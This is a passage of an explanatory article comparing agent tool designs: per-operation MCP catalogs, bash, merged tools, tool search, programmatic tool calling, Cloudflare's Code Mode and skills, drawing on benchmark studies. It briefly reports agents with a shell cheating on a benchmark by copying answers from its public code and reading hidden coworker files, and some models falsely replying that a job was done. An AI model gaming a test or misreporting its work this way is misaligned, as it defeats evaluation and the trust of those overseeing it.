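*TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tests a design close to the one Anthropic warns against, with a tool for nearly every operation. It builds on TheAgentCompany, an existing benchmark that simulates a small software company. The agent works with four services and messages coworkers played by language models. *TheMCPCompany* adds Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, where companies rent computers, databases and storage.

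They then built MCP servers for all five services, mostly by converting each operation in a service's programming interface into a tool. This produced 18,505 tools:

| Service | Use | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | cloud computing | 16,837 |
| GitLab | code and bug reports | 1,085 |
| RocketChat | messages | 520 |
| Plane | project management | 52 |
| ownCloud | files | 11 |

Some of the Azure calls needed up to 39 arguments. Creating a virtual machine, for example, requires specifying its disk, network and operating system, and the agent has to create several of these resources first.

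Six models attempted 175 tasks from the original benchmark in three ways. In the baseline, the agent used the services' websites through a text-based browser. In the second version, it had to search for suitable tools among the thousands available. In the third, the researchers gave it an average of 6.5 tools that they knew to be sufficient. Half of each task's score came from partial credit and half from completing the whole task. The table shows the average score, with the average cost per task in brackets.

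| Model | Text browser | Agent searches for tools | Right tools supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.2 ($2.20) | 52.3 ($0.85) | 54.5 ($0.66) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.1 ($5.02) | 48.8 ($2.75) | 56.4 ($2.13) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41.2 ($14.58) | 48.7 ($7.29) | 57.3 ($7.17) |
| GPT-5-mini | 33.4 ($0.41) | 32.1 ($0.26) | 49.3 ($0.17) |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.7 ($1.72) | 37.1 ($0.75) | 46.8 ($0.56) |
| o3 | 30.5 ($1.17) | 45.4 ($0.83) | 50.6 ($0.65) |

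Agents given the right tools scored an average of 13.79 points higher than agents using a browser, and cost $2.29 (54%) less per task. The browser agent had to navigate a website and read whole pages, while a tool performed the operation directly and returned only its result. However, a list of the right tools gives the agent part of the solution, because it shows which services and operations the task needs. No real user could supply such a list for every request, so this gain is best read as an upper limit.

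When the agent had to search, the average gain over the browser shrank to 5.39 points, although the cost was still about half the browser's. GPT-5 came within about two points of its score with the supplied list. GPT-5-mini did slightly worse than with the browser.

Failure to find the tools was only a small part of the problem, at least for GPT-4.1. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues examined the 24 tasks that it solved when given a list of tools but failed when it had to search for them. In only three did it fail to find the tools and give up. In eight it settled for the wrong tools and strayed from the instructions. In twelve it found the right tools but still didn't follow the instructions, for example by deleting only some of the projects when told to delete them all. The researchers suspect that the extra text from searching made the model worse at following instructions, but they didn't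 test this separately.

The choice of baseline limits what the study can show about primitives. The agents had a shell in all three versions, but the researchers intended them to reach the company's services through the browser or the MCP tools, and no version tested a shell with direct access to those services. The results therefore show that specific tools can beat a text browser, a weak baseline for this kind of work.

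*Is Bash All You Need?* nearly provides the missing comparison, using 174 tasks from the same simulated company. Its researchers wrote 60 tools tailored to those tasks, 54 for the four services and six for files.

| Model | 60 tools | Bash | Bash and 60 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.9% | 69.4% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 67.1% | 66.3% |

The first column probably makes the tools look worse than they are, because those agents had no shell, even for programming work. The last two columns are a better test because both agents could run programs, and the small differences between the agents could be due to chance. The two studies used different models and scoring rules, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Much of the gain in TheMCPCompany probably came from not using the browser, and a shell with direct access would also have avoided it.

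### The Azure tasks

Esfandiarpoor and colleagues also wrote 17 tasks for Azure, which agents attempted by searching for tools. Ten required a single action, such as deleting a resource. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 each completed nine. The other seven were composite tasks, in which the agent had to repair or extend a system made of several connected services. No model completed more than one of these, and the six models together succeeded in four of 42 attempts.

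In one composite task, the user reports only that a to-do app is stuck at "Loading list items". The app is stuck because it expects a different version of the database's interface than the database provides. The sample solution takes seven steps: find the app's parts, check their types, read the app's log, find the database, confirm its version, change the version and restart the app.

GPT-5 didn't find the tool for reading the log. It assumed without evidence that the problem was with passwords and access rights, and kept changing these until it ran out of budget. Claude Opus 4.1 identified the version mismatch, but tried to fix it by changing the app's settings and left the database unchanged.

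Another task was to switch an app's database access from a key to role-based access. Both models disabled the key without changing the app's code to use the new method, so the app stopped working. GPT-5 recommended the code change in its closing summary, as something to do later.

The researchers had solved every task with the available tools, so no necessary operation was missing. The models lacked knowledge of how the services depend on one another, and they often failed to check whether a repair had worked. A tool that wraps one operation encodes how to perform it but not how to diagnose a fault. Someone could write a tool that compares an app's expected database version with the actual one, but only after realizing that a mismatch was likely.

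Seven tasks are too few for precise conclusions, and all six models date from 2025, so newer ones may do much better. The researchers also didn't run the Azure tasks through a browser or shell for comparison. The failures therefore show that having every operation available was not enough for these models, but they don't show that another interface would have worked better.

### Upkeep, overlap and unforeseen tasks

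Someone has to write each purpose-built tool and keep it suited to both the service and the model. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* describes a harness with fifteen tools, although a model typically uses only two. In this harness, Anthropic's models use an editor that replaces pieces of text, OpenAI's use one called `apply_patch`, and xAI's Grok uses separate tools for reading, editing and writing. The harness also includes a "think" tool only for older models.

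A service's documentation may not be good enough to turn directly into tools. In TheMCPCompany, many of RocketChat's operations had poor descriptions, so the researchers had an agent rewrite them from documentation on the web. An agent that sends requests from a shell needs good documentation too, but it can look up the relevant page during the task.

When tools overlap, an agent has more chances to choose the wrong one. The GitLab server in TheMCPCompany has one tool that searches everything and another that searches only bug reports. RocketChat has separate tools for messaging a room and messaging a person. One agent needed to send a direct message but found the room tool first, so it posted in a public channel and tagged the person. Anthropic suggests beginning each tool's name with its service, as in `asana_search` and `jira_search`. These prefixes distinguish tools from different services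 but help less when two tools for the same service do similar things.

A fixed list also fails when a task needs an operation that nobody included. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* describes an agent with MCP tools that found the right item in a company's catalog but had no tool for ordering it. An agent with a terminal could complete the order by sending the request itself. TheMCPCompany avoided this problem because its researchers reviewed every task in advance and added the tools that Plane's official server lacked. Developers can't do that for requests users haven't made yet.

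Agents can sometimes fill such gaps themselves. In one version of the experiment in *Is Bash All You Need?*, agents with bash could save scripts and reuse them in later tasks. On the second benchmark, a collection of tasks from banking, consulting and law, the script they used most, in 254 of 960 runs, extracted text from documents. The supplied catalog had no direct equivalent. Saving scripts didn't raise scores above those for plain bash, though, probably because the agents could write similar code again when they needed it.

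For some tasks, it helps to limit an agent to a fixed list of actions. While developing the experiment, the researchers noticed that agents with a shell sometimes cheated. Some copied answers from the benchmark's public code, and others read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of asking them questions. The researchers had to block access to the code and encrypt the files before running the real test. They recommend bash where a company can isolate the programs an agent runs. Where security or compliance rules call for an approved list of actions, they recommend programmatic tool calling limited to that list, although it scored 21 points below bash on the software-company tasks and 8 points below on the professional ones.

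## What happens when only the division into tools is varied?

Bash and a catalog of 60 tools differ in much more than the number of tools. To find out whether the number matters by itself, researchers have to keep the operations the same and change only how they are divided into tools. Such an experiment can test the common advice to keep the list of tools short, but it can't show whether a shell is better than a catalog, since a shell has no fixed set of operations.

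### One smart home, four interfaces

Paschalides and colleagues built MCP-GRANITE, the benchmark with the `smart_home` tool, for this purpose. They wrote 81 scenarios involving connected devices, nine in each of nine areas, including farming, robotics and healthcare. Nine models attempted every scenario three times through each of four interfaces, for 8,748 runs.

In one scenario, the user asks for the full night security protocol. The agent has to set the living room to night mode, lock the doors, switch on camera recording with night vision, check the front-door sensor, review recent events, and create a rule that sounds the alarm if a door opens after 11 p.m. The reference solution depends on the interface:

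- With eight tools, it takes eight calls. Each call is simple, such as `read_sensor` with the identifier of the front-door sensor.
- With four tools, it takes three calls: `set_room_mode` for the living room, `get_room_status` for the front door and `manage_automation` for the alarm rule.
- With two tools, it takes five calls. `smart_home_query` reads information and `smart_home_control` changes things, and an `action` argument names the operation.
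- With one tool, it takes five calls to `smart_home`.

The table gives the averages for all nine models. The selection score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when an agent leaves out a needed tool or calls an unnecessary one.

| Tools offered | Tasks completed | Tool selection score | Arguments correct | Runs without any tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 10.2% |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 10.7% |
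| 2 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 14.6% |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 28.2% |

Eight of the nine models completed the most tasks with four tools. Paschalides and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which merging tools makes it easier to choose a tool but harder to fill in its arguments. The name `read_sensor` identifies the operation, so the model only has to supply the sensor. With `smart_home`, the model has to put the operation, the device and the settings into the arguments, and know which settings belong to which operation. Even with only one tool to choose from, the models made no call in more than a quarter of runs. Some responded that the job was done, and others requested tools from their training that the server didn't offer.

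The argument scores only partly fit this explanation. They are lowest with eight to ten tools, where each call is simplest, probably because the scoring counts every argument of a missing call as wrong. No model averaged more than 3.7 calls per scenario, so a scenario that needs eight calls gets a low score even if the model gets every argument right in the calls it makes. Comparing two tools with one is fairer, since the night protocol takes five calls either way. Excluding runs with no calls, which score zero, about 45% of arguments are correct with two tools and 36% with one, so the arguments do seem to get harder with a single tool.

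The four-tool interface also changed more than how the functions were divided into tools. Three calls can cover the whole night protocol only if some of them do the work of several smaller ones, presumably by including the locks and the camera in the room's night mode. This builds more knowledge of the task into the tools, as Anthropic's `schedule_event` does. The harness also stopped agents after ten steps, and the hardest scenarios needed nine or ten calls, so an agent that made one call at a time through the finest interface had almost no room for a mistake. Some of the advantage of four tools therefore probably comes from needing fewer calls.

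The paper emphasizes that Llama 3.2, with 3.2 billion parameters and the best interface, beat a model with 20.9 billion and a worse interface. But Llama 3.2 also won when both models had the same four tools, by 0.61 to 0.44. More than half of the larger model's runs ended in errors, mostly because it wrote malformed calls. Across all four interfaces, the best model completed 76% of tasks and the worst 19%, a far larger difference than any between interfaces.

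The models were small, from 268 million to 20.9 billion parameters, and compressed to run on one modest graphics card. The services were simulations with fixed replies. No agent had a shell or more than ten tools, so we can't infer from the results how a frontier model would handle hundreds of tools.

### Merging and splitting with the job held constant

A second experiment, in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to changing only the division into tools. Its software converts a set of tools into equivalent sets, translates every call back into the original operations, and checks that each new set can carry out the same actions and leave the system in the same state. The main test has 168 operations in 12 subject areas and 2,748 tasks. Nine open models attempted the tasks with 32 versions of the tools, and two closed models, gpt-6-luna and GLM-5.3-Flash,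 attempted them with 13 of those versions.

Merging all the operations of a subject area into one tool lowered the open models' success by a median of 19 points. Splitting tools did little harm, even when it produced more than ten times as many tools. To split a tool, the software moves the value of an argument into the tool's name. For example, a tool that sets a room's mode to "day" or "night" would become two tools, one for each mode.

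The result for merging agrees with MCP-GRANITE's poor scores for a single tool. The result for splitting makes it less likely that eight tools were simply too many for the models in MCP-GRANITE. It also supports the idea that the four-tool interface did best partly because it shortened the job.

The layout of the arguments could matter more than the number of tools. A merged tool can take its arguments as a flat list or as a nested structure, with one group of values inside another. Every open model lost between 19 and 73 points with the nested form. Models from the recent Qwen3.5 family lost less than 7 points with the flat list but succeeded in only 20% to 25% of tasks with the nested form. A developer who compares one merged tool with many separate ones might therefore be measuring the effect of a badly chosen argument format. Merging related operations also worked better than merging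 random ones.

Success also varied for the two closed models, by 32 points between equivalent versions for each, but they had trouble with different versions than the open models did. Most open models failed when one operation required several dependent calls, such as opening a transaction, entering the arguments one at a time and then committing it. The closed models did worst with versions that showed them a large catalog of tools. In one of these, every tool's name began with the name of its group, which resembles Anthropic's advice on prefixes. The catalog's size may have caused the poor results, so they aren't good evidence against prefixes.

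Training can remove some of these weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the original tools alone, most of its trouble with other versions remained. Training it on a mixture of versions with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, reduced the trouble without lowering its score on the original tools. The improvement carried over to new combinations of the changes it had trained on, but not to new kinds of change. An interface is therefore good partly because the model has met something like it in training, and bash has this advantage too.

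### Tools written by people and by other models

Both experiments took the tools as given, but the benefit of a tool also depends on who wrote it. Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool Illusion*, studied this with web agents, which normally work by clicking and typing on web pages. They used WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of a shop, the shop's administration system, GitLab, a discussion forum and a map. Five models attempted its tasks with and without the extra tools of three existing systems:

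- Hybrid-Agent provides the operations that the websites' own developers offer to programmers, an average of 437 per site.
- SkillWeaver has an average of 88 tools per site. GPT-4o explored the sites, set itself tasks, and saved successful sequences of clicks and typing as functions.
- WALT has an average of eight per site, each for a common function such as searching or sorting. GPT-5-mini probably wrote these, since it is the default model in WALT's published code.

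The table shows the percentage of WebArena tasks completed without the extra tools and then with them.

| Model | Hybrid-Agent, human-made | SkillWeaver, by GPT-4o | WALT, by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5 → 49.9 | 39.2 → 37.4 | 52.9 → 50.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.3 → 38.9 | 26.0 → 27.3 | 46.2 → 46.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26.2 → 42.7 | 32.8 → 30.4 | 44.5 → 46.6 |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 16.6 → 31.2 | 23.6 → 22.9 | 35.3 → 40.2 |
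| GPT-5-nano | 10.1 → 22.5 | 11.0 → 13.1 | 24.4 → 28.6 |

The human-made tools raised every model's score by at least 12 points. The model-written tools mainly helped models weaker than the one that wrote them. In WALT, the three models that scored below GPT-5-mini without tools all improved, GPT-5-mini barely changed, and GPT-5 got slightly worse. In SkillWeaver, only GPT-5-nano was clearly weaker than GPT-4o, and it was the only model to improve both on this benchmark and on a second one with more visual tasks.

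Lou and colleagues interpret this as a transfer of ability from the tool's author to its user. A saved sequence contains the author's way of doing a task. A weaker model gains a procedure it might not have found, while a stronger model may already have a better one and takes on the author's mistakes if it uses the tool. This may also explain why SkillWeaver reported that weaker models gained more from tools and WALT reported the opposite. Each paper covered only its own tools and a narrow selection of models.

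To check the interpretation, Lou and colleagues had three models write the tools, for one website per system because writing tools is expensive. On WALT's discussion forum, GPT-5 completed 47.4% of tasks without tools, 37.7% with tools written by GPT-4o, 39.5% with GPT-5-mini's, and 48.2% with its own, which is about one task more than without any. GPT-5-nano rose from 17.5% without tools to 24.6%, 27.2% and 29.8% with the same three sets. The pattern was less clear on SkillWeaver's site, the shop's administration system, where GPT-5-mini gained a few points even with GPT-4o's tools.

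The human-made and model-written tools also differ in how they reach the website. The human-made tools send requests directly to the website's server, whereas the model-written ones mostly replay actions in a browser. A replayed click can fail because the page has changed or because two buttons match the same description, which happened often in SkillWeaver. Some of the difference in their results therefore comes from the method of access.

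### Why very specific tools went unused

A large share of SkillWeaver's tools went unused throughout the WebArena test. Many of them packed an entire task into one function. One takes an order number, opens the list of orders, finds the order, creates an invoice and then creates a shipment. It works only when the order still needs both and the user wants both. An agent that has to ship an order that already has an invoice can't use the tool, even though half of its steps would be right.

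Hybrid-Agent's tools were mostly small, and agents combined them. Agents used at least two different tools in 52% of tasks with Hybrid-Agent, compared with 25% with SkillWeaver and 18% with WALT. They used no tools in 11% of tasks with Hybrid-Agent and 45% with WALT, whose eight tools per site left many requests uncovered. Lou and colleagues recommend building tools for fixed, repeatable operations that together cover most of what users want, and leaving decisions that depend on the current page to the agent.

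All three systems generally used more tokens with the small tools than without them, though. Hybrid-Agent's increase was the largest because of the size of its catalog. It also needed more steps, because agents spent some of them finding and inspecting tools. Only WALT reduced the number of steps.

The knowledge in a bad tool can still be useful in another form. Lou and colleagues turned SkillWeaver's functions into written instructions that the agent could follow, adapt or ignore. GPT-5 did better with the instructions than with the functions or with no help, so a strong model apparently benefits from knowing a procedure but not from having to run it unchanged. GPT-5-nano didn't share GPT-5's advantage, probably because it had trouble working out which parts of the instructions applied.

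### Training a model to choose the size of its steps

An agent can also have both small tools and larger ones built from them, and choose between them at each step. In a pilot study reported in *CIPO* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a composite skill, which runs several tool calls in one go, gave a better result than a single call in 37% of the situations examined. The single call was better in 21%, and the two were about equal in the rest. Always choosing the same option would therefore be wrong fairly often.

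They built the composites from records of successful runs. Their program finds the two calls that most often occur next to each other, joins them into one unit, and repeats this for up to 50 rounds. It limits each composite to six calls, because without limits the library fills up with overlapping versions of the same routine.

Frequent sequences of calls rarely work as fixed programs. Agents often list a directory and then read a file, but which file to read varies, so the composite tool that does both takes an argument specifying how to choose it. If a step fails, the tool returns what it has done so far and the agent continues with single calls. The refund tool from the earlier example could also work this way. If a customer had three charges, it could return them to the agent instead of only an error.

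Li and colleagues then trained two older models with seven and eight billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, to choose. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a whole attempt, so it gives little information about any one choice within it. CIPO goes back to the first point in an attempt where the other kind of action was possible, takes that action instead, and lets the model finish the task again. If *R* is the reward for an attempt, the difference between the two is

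Δ = *R*(alternative) − *R*(original)

The program multiplies Δ by a constant α and limits the result to the range from −ε to ε. It adds this number to the reward of the alternative and subtracts it from the reward of the original. For example, if α is 0.5, ε is 0.2, and the rewards are 0.6 for the original and 0.9 for the alternative, then Δ is 0.3 and the adjustment is 0.15, so the rewards become 0.45 and 1.05. The two attempts are identical up to the choice, so the difference in their rewards is better evidence about that choice than a comparison of unrelated attempts. It is still noisy, since the model may do other things differently afterwards.

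| Training method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Imitation of successful runs, with composites | 22.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, single calls only | 26.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, with composites | 29.3% |
| CIPO | 36.5% |

The averages cover three benchmarks and both models. Offering composites during ordinary reinforcement learning added less than 3 points, and training the model to choose between the two kinds of action added another 7. CIPO also reduced the number of decisions the model made by 15.5%. Another language model judged success and counted partial success, so the percentages are probably higher than a strict test would give. Li and colleagues did not test frontier models, which may already make this choice well without special training.

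### Why the results conflict

MCP-GRANITE favors four tools over eight to ten, but Liu and colleagues found that splitting tools does little harm. Lou and colleagues found that GPT-5 did better with hundreds of human-made tools and slightly worse with eight model-written ones. These results don't establish a best number of tools, because other differences between the experiments matter more.

One of them is whether the tools cover the task. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* is the clearest case because two of its catalogs were almost the same size. The success rates below are for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

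| Platform | Number of MCP tools | Success with MCP tools | Success with a terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 83 | 11.5% | 73.6% |
| GitLab | 81 | 45.2% | 76.5% |
| ERPNext | 7 | 55.6% | 67.6% |

The agent with tools did worst on ServiceNow, where many tasks required operations that none of the 83 tools performed. Its results came closest to the terminal agent's on ERPNext, where a few tools can create, read, change or delete any type of record. This may be evidence for a short list of general tools, but the ERPNext tools also left fewer of the needed operations uncovered. Better coverage is probably also why Hybrid-Agent's large catalog worked well.

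The baseline matters just as much. Without extra tools, GPT-5 completed 36.5% of WebArena tasks in Hybrid-Agent and 52.9% in WALT, and WALT's figure is higher than Hybrid-Agent's even with its tools. Hybrid-Agent gave the model a long, repetitive text version of each page, cut off at a limit, while WALT gave it a simplified page and a screenshot. When Lou and colleagues added screenshots to Hybrid-Agent, the benefit of its tools shrank from 10.9 to 6.0 points on the shop's administration system and from 18.8 to 16.0 on the forum. Part of the gain from human-made tools therefore came from avoiding a poor view of the web page, as in TheMCPCompany.

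The strength of the model explains much of the remaining conflict. WALT's tools helped GPT-5-nano and hindered GPT-5, and the smallest Nemotron model similarly needed purpose-built tools more than the larger ones did. Strong models can still benefit from a tool that gives them access to something otherwise out of reach. Even GPT-5 gained from direct access to a website's server, which skill at clicking can't replace.

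Comparisons between complete products, such as a new agent with a few tools against Claude Code or OpenClaw, provide little evidence about the effect of the division into tools, because the rest of the harness also differs and the new agent's developer usually runs the test.

### The experiment that is missing

No published test compares all the main designs on the same operations with a current frontier model. Liu and colleagues come closest, but every version of their tools must translate back into a fixed list of operations, which rules out a shell. *Is Bash All You Need?* included a shell but didn't test other ways of dividing its software-company tools.

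The missing experiment would give one model the same service, documentation, credentials and budget in five versions:

- one tool for each operation
- a few tools that group related operations, without bundling several into one call
- one tool with an `action` argument
- one general tool that can send any request the service accepts
- a shell that can send the same requests

All five would reach the same operations, so gaps in a catalog couldn't determine the result. The last two would also separate access to every operation from the ability to run programs on the results, two advantages that most studies of bash combine. If the general request tool did as well as the shell, access would be the advantage that matters. If the shell did better, the ability to run programs on the results would probably be the reason.

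Bundled tools such as `schedule_event` need a separate test because they change how much work each call does. People should write some of these tools, and models weaker and stronger than the one using them should write others, all before seeing the test tasks. Some of the tasks should need combinations that none of the writers foresaw.

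## How can an agent use thousands of tools without reading them all?

Developers rarely decide how an outside service divides its operations into tools. They connect an agent to several MCP servers and get whatever tools each one offers. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, adds up the size of the full tool definitions for five services, including each tool's name, description and schema.

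| Service | Use | Tools | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | code and bug reports | 35 | about 26,000 |
| Slack | messages | 11 | about 21,000 |
| Sentry | error reports | 5 | about 3,000 |
| Grafana | monitoring | 5 | about 3,000 |
| Splunk | log search | 2 | about 2,000 |
| Total | | 58 | about 55,000 |

The model has to read all 55,000 tokens before it starts on the user's request. Slack's definitions average about 1,900 tokens each and GitHub's about 740, so the number of tools is a poor guide to how many tokens their definitions use. Anthropic has seen definitions take up 134,000 tokens in its own work. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that MCP definitions used 40% of the available context at startup in another coding agent.

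A long list also leads to wrong choices. According to Anthropic, the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) measured the effect on ToolBench, a large collection of real web services. The model picked the right tool 92.4% of the time with 15 tools in the prompt, but only 78.2% of the time with 640.

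### Searching for tools

A harness can instead leave most definitions out of the prompt and let the model look them up. Researchers tried this before it became a product feature. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) describes ToolLLM, which uses a neural network to find suitable operations, and AnyTool, which narrows down tens of thousands of them through a tree of categories. Anthropic's version, called tool search, works as follows:

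1. The developer sends all the definitions to Anthropic's servers but marks most of them as deferred. The servers keep the deferred ones out of the model's prompt.
2. The model starts with a search tool, which takes about 500 tokens, and any tools the developer left unmarked. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* recommends leaving the three to five most frequently used tools unmarked.
3. When the model needs something else, it sends a query such as "github". The search compares the query with the names and descriptions of the tools and their arguments. It looks either for an exact text pattern or for shared words, with more weight on rare words.
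4. The servers add the full definitions of the matching tools to the conversation, and the model can then call them. Three to five definitions take about 3,000 tokens.

In an example with more than 50 tools, this cut the initial context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. New definitions appear later in the conversation, so the beginning of the prompt stays the same and the provider can reuse its earlier processing of it.

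*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Codex defers MCP tools by default. Hermes, another agent, switches to search only when the definitions from MCP servers and plugins would fill more than 10% of the context window. The threshold makes sense because each search adds a step, and Anthropic expects search to help little with fewer than ten tools.

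In Anthropic's 2025 internal tests with large tool libraries, tool search raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. Opus 4 gained far more points, but the two models' failure rates fell by similar proportions, about half for Opus 4 and two-fifths for Opus 4.5. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published neither the tasks nor their number.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, from March 2026, compared tool search with a full list of tools on 250 tasks from MCP Atlas, a benchmark made by Scale. With tools from 36 servers, search reduced total token use by 47% but did not change accuracy. Newer models may be less confused by long lists, but the two companies also used different tasks and slightly different designs. GPT-5.4 also receives a short list of the available tools to consult before searching. The saving in tokens is therefore better established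 than the gain in accuracy.

With a large enough catalog, search is the only option. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, the definitions of 752 Alibaba Cloud tools don't fit in the model's context window. The quality of the search matters a lot. With a catalog of 3,616, the model picked the right tool 81.6% of the time from the 15 candidates that the best search method gave it. Two older search methods reached 72.1% and 70.6%.

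Returning more candidates would not necessarily help. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) found that searches returning 100 candidates instead of 10 almost always included a right one, but the model's accuracy fell by 10 to 16 points and token use rose tenfold. The paper's framework comes from document search, but the paper extends the argument to tools. Listing all 58 tools in Anthropic's example guarantees that the right one is included, but doesn't help the model recognize it.

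Whether a search finds a tool also depends on how the tool's author named and described it. A tool named `query_db_orders` with the description "Execute order query" is hard to find, whereas `search_customer_orders` with a description that lists what it can search by is easier. The model also needs a reason to search, so Anthropic recommends telling it which services it can reach. Weaker models may still struggle with search, as GPT-5-mini did in TheMCPCompany.

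An agent that finds the right tool may still call it incorrectly. A schema can specify that a due date is text, but not whether the service requires "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". Anthropic lets developers add sample calls to a tool's definition, which raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90% in its internal tests. The samples make each definition longer, but with tool search the model reads them only for the tools it finds.

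### Calling tools from code

Tool results can take up more space than the definitions. In Anthropic's example, a manager asks which engineering team members exceeded their travel budget in the third quarter. The agent has three tools: `get_team_members` lists the people in a department, `get_expenses` returns one person's expenses for a quarter, and `get_budget_by_level` returns the spending limit for a job level.

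With ordinary tool calls, the model fetches a list of 20 people and then requests each person's expenses. Each reply has 50 to 100 lines for flights, hotels and meals, and Anthropic puts the total at over 2,000 lines. The model has to read them all, add up each person's spending and compare it with the limit.

With programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short Python script to do this. The script fetches the team, looks up the limit for each job level, fetches everyone's expenses, adds them up and prints the people who are over the limit. It runs in a sandbox and pauses at each tool call while the developer's software runs the tool. The result goes back to the script, so the model never reads the individual expenses, only the final list of two or three people.

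On complex research tasks, average token use fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on finding information in internal documents and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a benchmark Anthropic lists as GIA. These gains are small, and without the number of tasks we can't tell whether they could be due to chance. A single script also saves time, though less when the model can request several ordinary calls at once.

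Reported savings since then vary widely. OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) quotes a customer, the financial research company Rogo, that used 21% fewer input tokens with no loss of quality. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 to call tools from code. AIMultiple's *Code execution with MCP* measured a 78.5% reduction in input tokens, from 771,000 to 165,000. The model produced 2.2 times as much output because it had to write the code, but output was a small part of the total, so overall use still fell by 77.4%. The saving probably depends mostly on how much of the data the model would otherwise have to read.

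Keeping data from the model can also hide mistakes. Anthropic's sample script adds up every expense that `get_expenses` returns and compares the sum with the travel limit. If the tool also returned other expenses, such as a new laptop, the script could flag someone as over budget who had stayed within the travel limit, and the model wouldn't see the laptop expense that caused the error.

OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends ordinary tool calls, rather than a script, when each result should influence what the model does next. For example, the model would have to read a list of expenses to decide which ones look suspicious. The model also needs to know what form the results will take, because it writes the script before seeing them. Developers can specify the form in a second schema, and OpenAI recommends ordinary calls when they don't know it in advance.

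### Anthropic's and Cloudflare's designs

An agent still has to find out which functions are available before it can write a script that calls them. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, also from November 2025, proposes turning every MCP server into a folder and every tool into a code file. The agent lists the folders and opens the files it needs, as a coding agent does when exploring an unfamiliar project, then writes a script that uses those tools.

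In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to download the transcript of a sales meeting from Google Drive and attach it to a customer's record in Salesforce. With ordinary tool calls, the model has to copy the whole transcript from one call into the next, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. A script passes the transcript on directly. Anthropic states that its design reduces token use from 150,000 to 2,000, but doesn't describe a test that produced these numbers. The software around the model can also replace names and email addresses with placeholders and restore the originals when the script sends them to another tool.

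Cloudflare, a company that runs internet infrastructure, had published a similar design, Code Mode, in September 2025. It converts MCP tools into functions in the programming language TypeScript and gives the model a single tool that runs code. In *Code Mode*, Varda and Pai argue that models write code better than they call tools because the training data contains only a small, artificial set of tool calls, but they report no scores to support this. The original version loaded all the function definitions into the context window, so it saved more tokens on tool results than on definitions.

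A later version solved this for Cloudflare's own services, which have more than 2,500 operations. Carey's *Code Mode* describes an MCP server from February 2026 with two tools, `search` and `execute`, both of which accept JavaScript code. Suppose a user asks the agent to protect a website from attacks that flood it with traffic. The agent first sends `search` a few lines of code that filter the full list of operations for those related to firewalls and rulesets, and gets ten back. After a second search for the types of rule available, the agent uses `execute` to list the website's existing rules and read their settings. This takes four tool calls, though Carey's example ends before the agent changes any settings.

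Cloudflare can add operations without adding to its two tools. The definitions of those tools take about 1,000 tokens, while defining every operation as a separate tool would take 1.17 million. This comparison overstates the advantage over tool search, which would not load all those definitions either. The results of `search` also use tokens, though the agent's code can keep them short.

| Design | How the model learns what is available | Where the code runs | What the agent's harness receives |
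|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's programmatic tool calling | definitions in the prompt | a sandbox at the model's provider | each call, by tool name |
| Anthropic's code execution with MCP | files that the agent opens | a sandbox that the agent's developer provides | each call, by tool name |
| Cloudflare's original Code Mode | all function definitions in the prompt | a sandbox that the agent's developer provides | each call, by tool name |
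| Cloudflare's server with `search` and `execute` | code that searches the list of operations | Cloudflare's server | the code as a whole |

Developers can also combine designs. OpenAI's version of programmatic tool calling lets them defer loading tools, but the model has to find those tools before it starts a script because a running script can't search for more. Code Mode is now on by default in Cloudflare's portals, which put several MCP servers behind one address, according to *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026).

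Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* (2026) recommends Cloudflare's two-tool design for services with hundreds of operations. For smaller services, Anthropic still recommends bundling several steps into one tool.

### Skills

A model can have access to an operation without knowing when to use it, as the failed Azure repairs showed. Developers can supply this knowledge in a skill, a folder of written instructions that the agent reads when they become relevant. The folder can also contain scripts and reference material.

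Skills load in two stages, according to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*. At startup, the model sees only each skill's name, a short description and the conditions for using it. If the model decides a skill applies, the harness loads the full instructions, which can run to several pages. An agent can therefore have many skills without using much context, but it may miss one whose description doesn't match the task.

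In the refund example, a skill could contain instructions to reverse the later of two charges, skip customers who placed two identical orders, and check whether a refund has already gone out. The agent would follow these instructions using the general tools it already has, and could adapt them to a customer with three charges. This flexibility may explain why SkillWeaver's procedures helped GPT-5 more as instructions than as functions.

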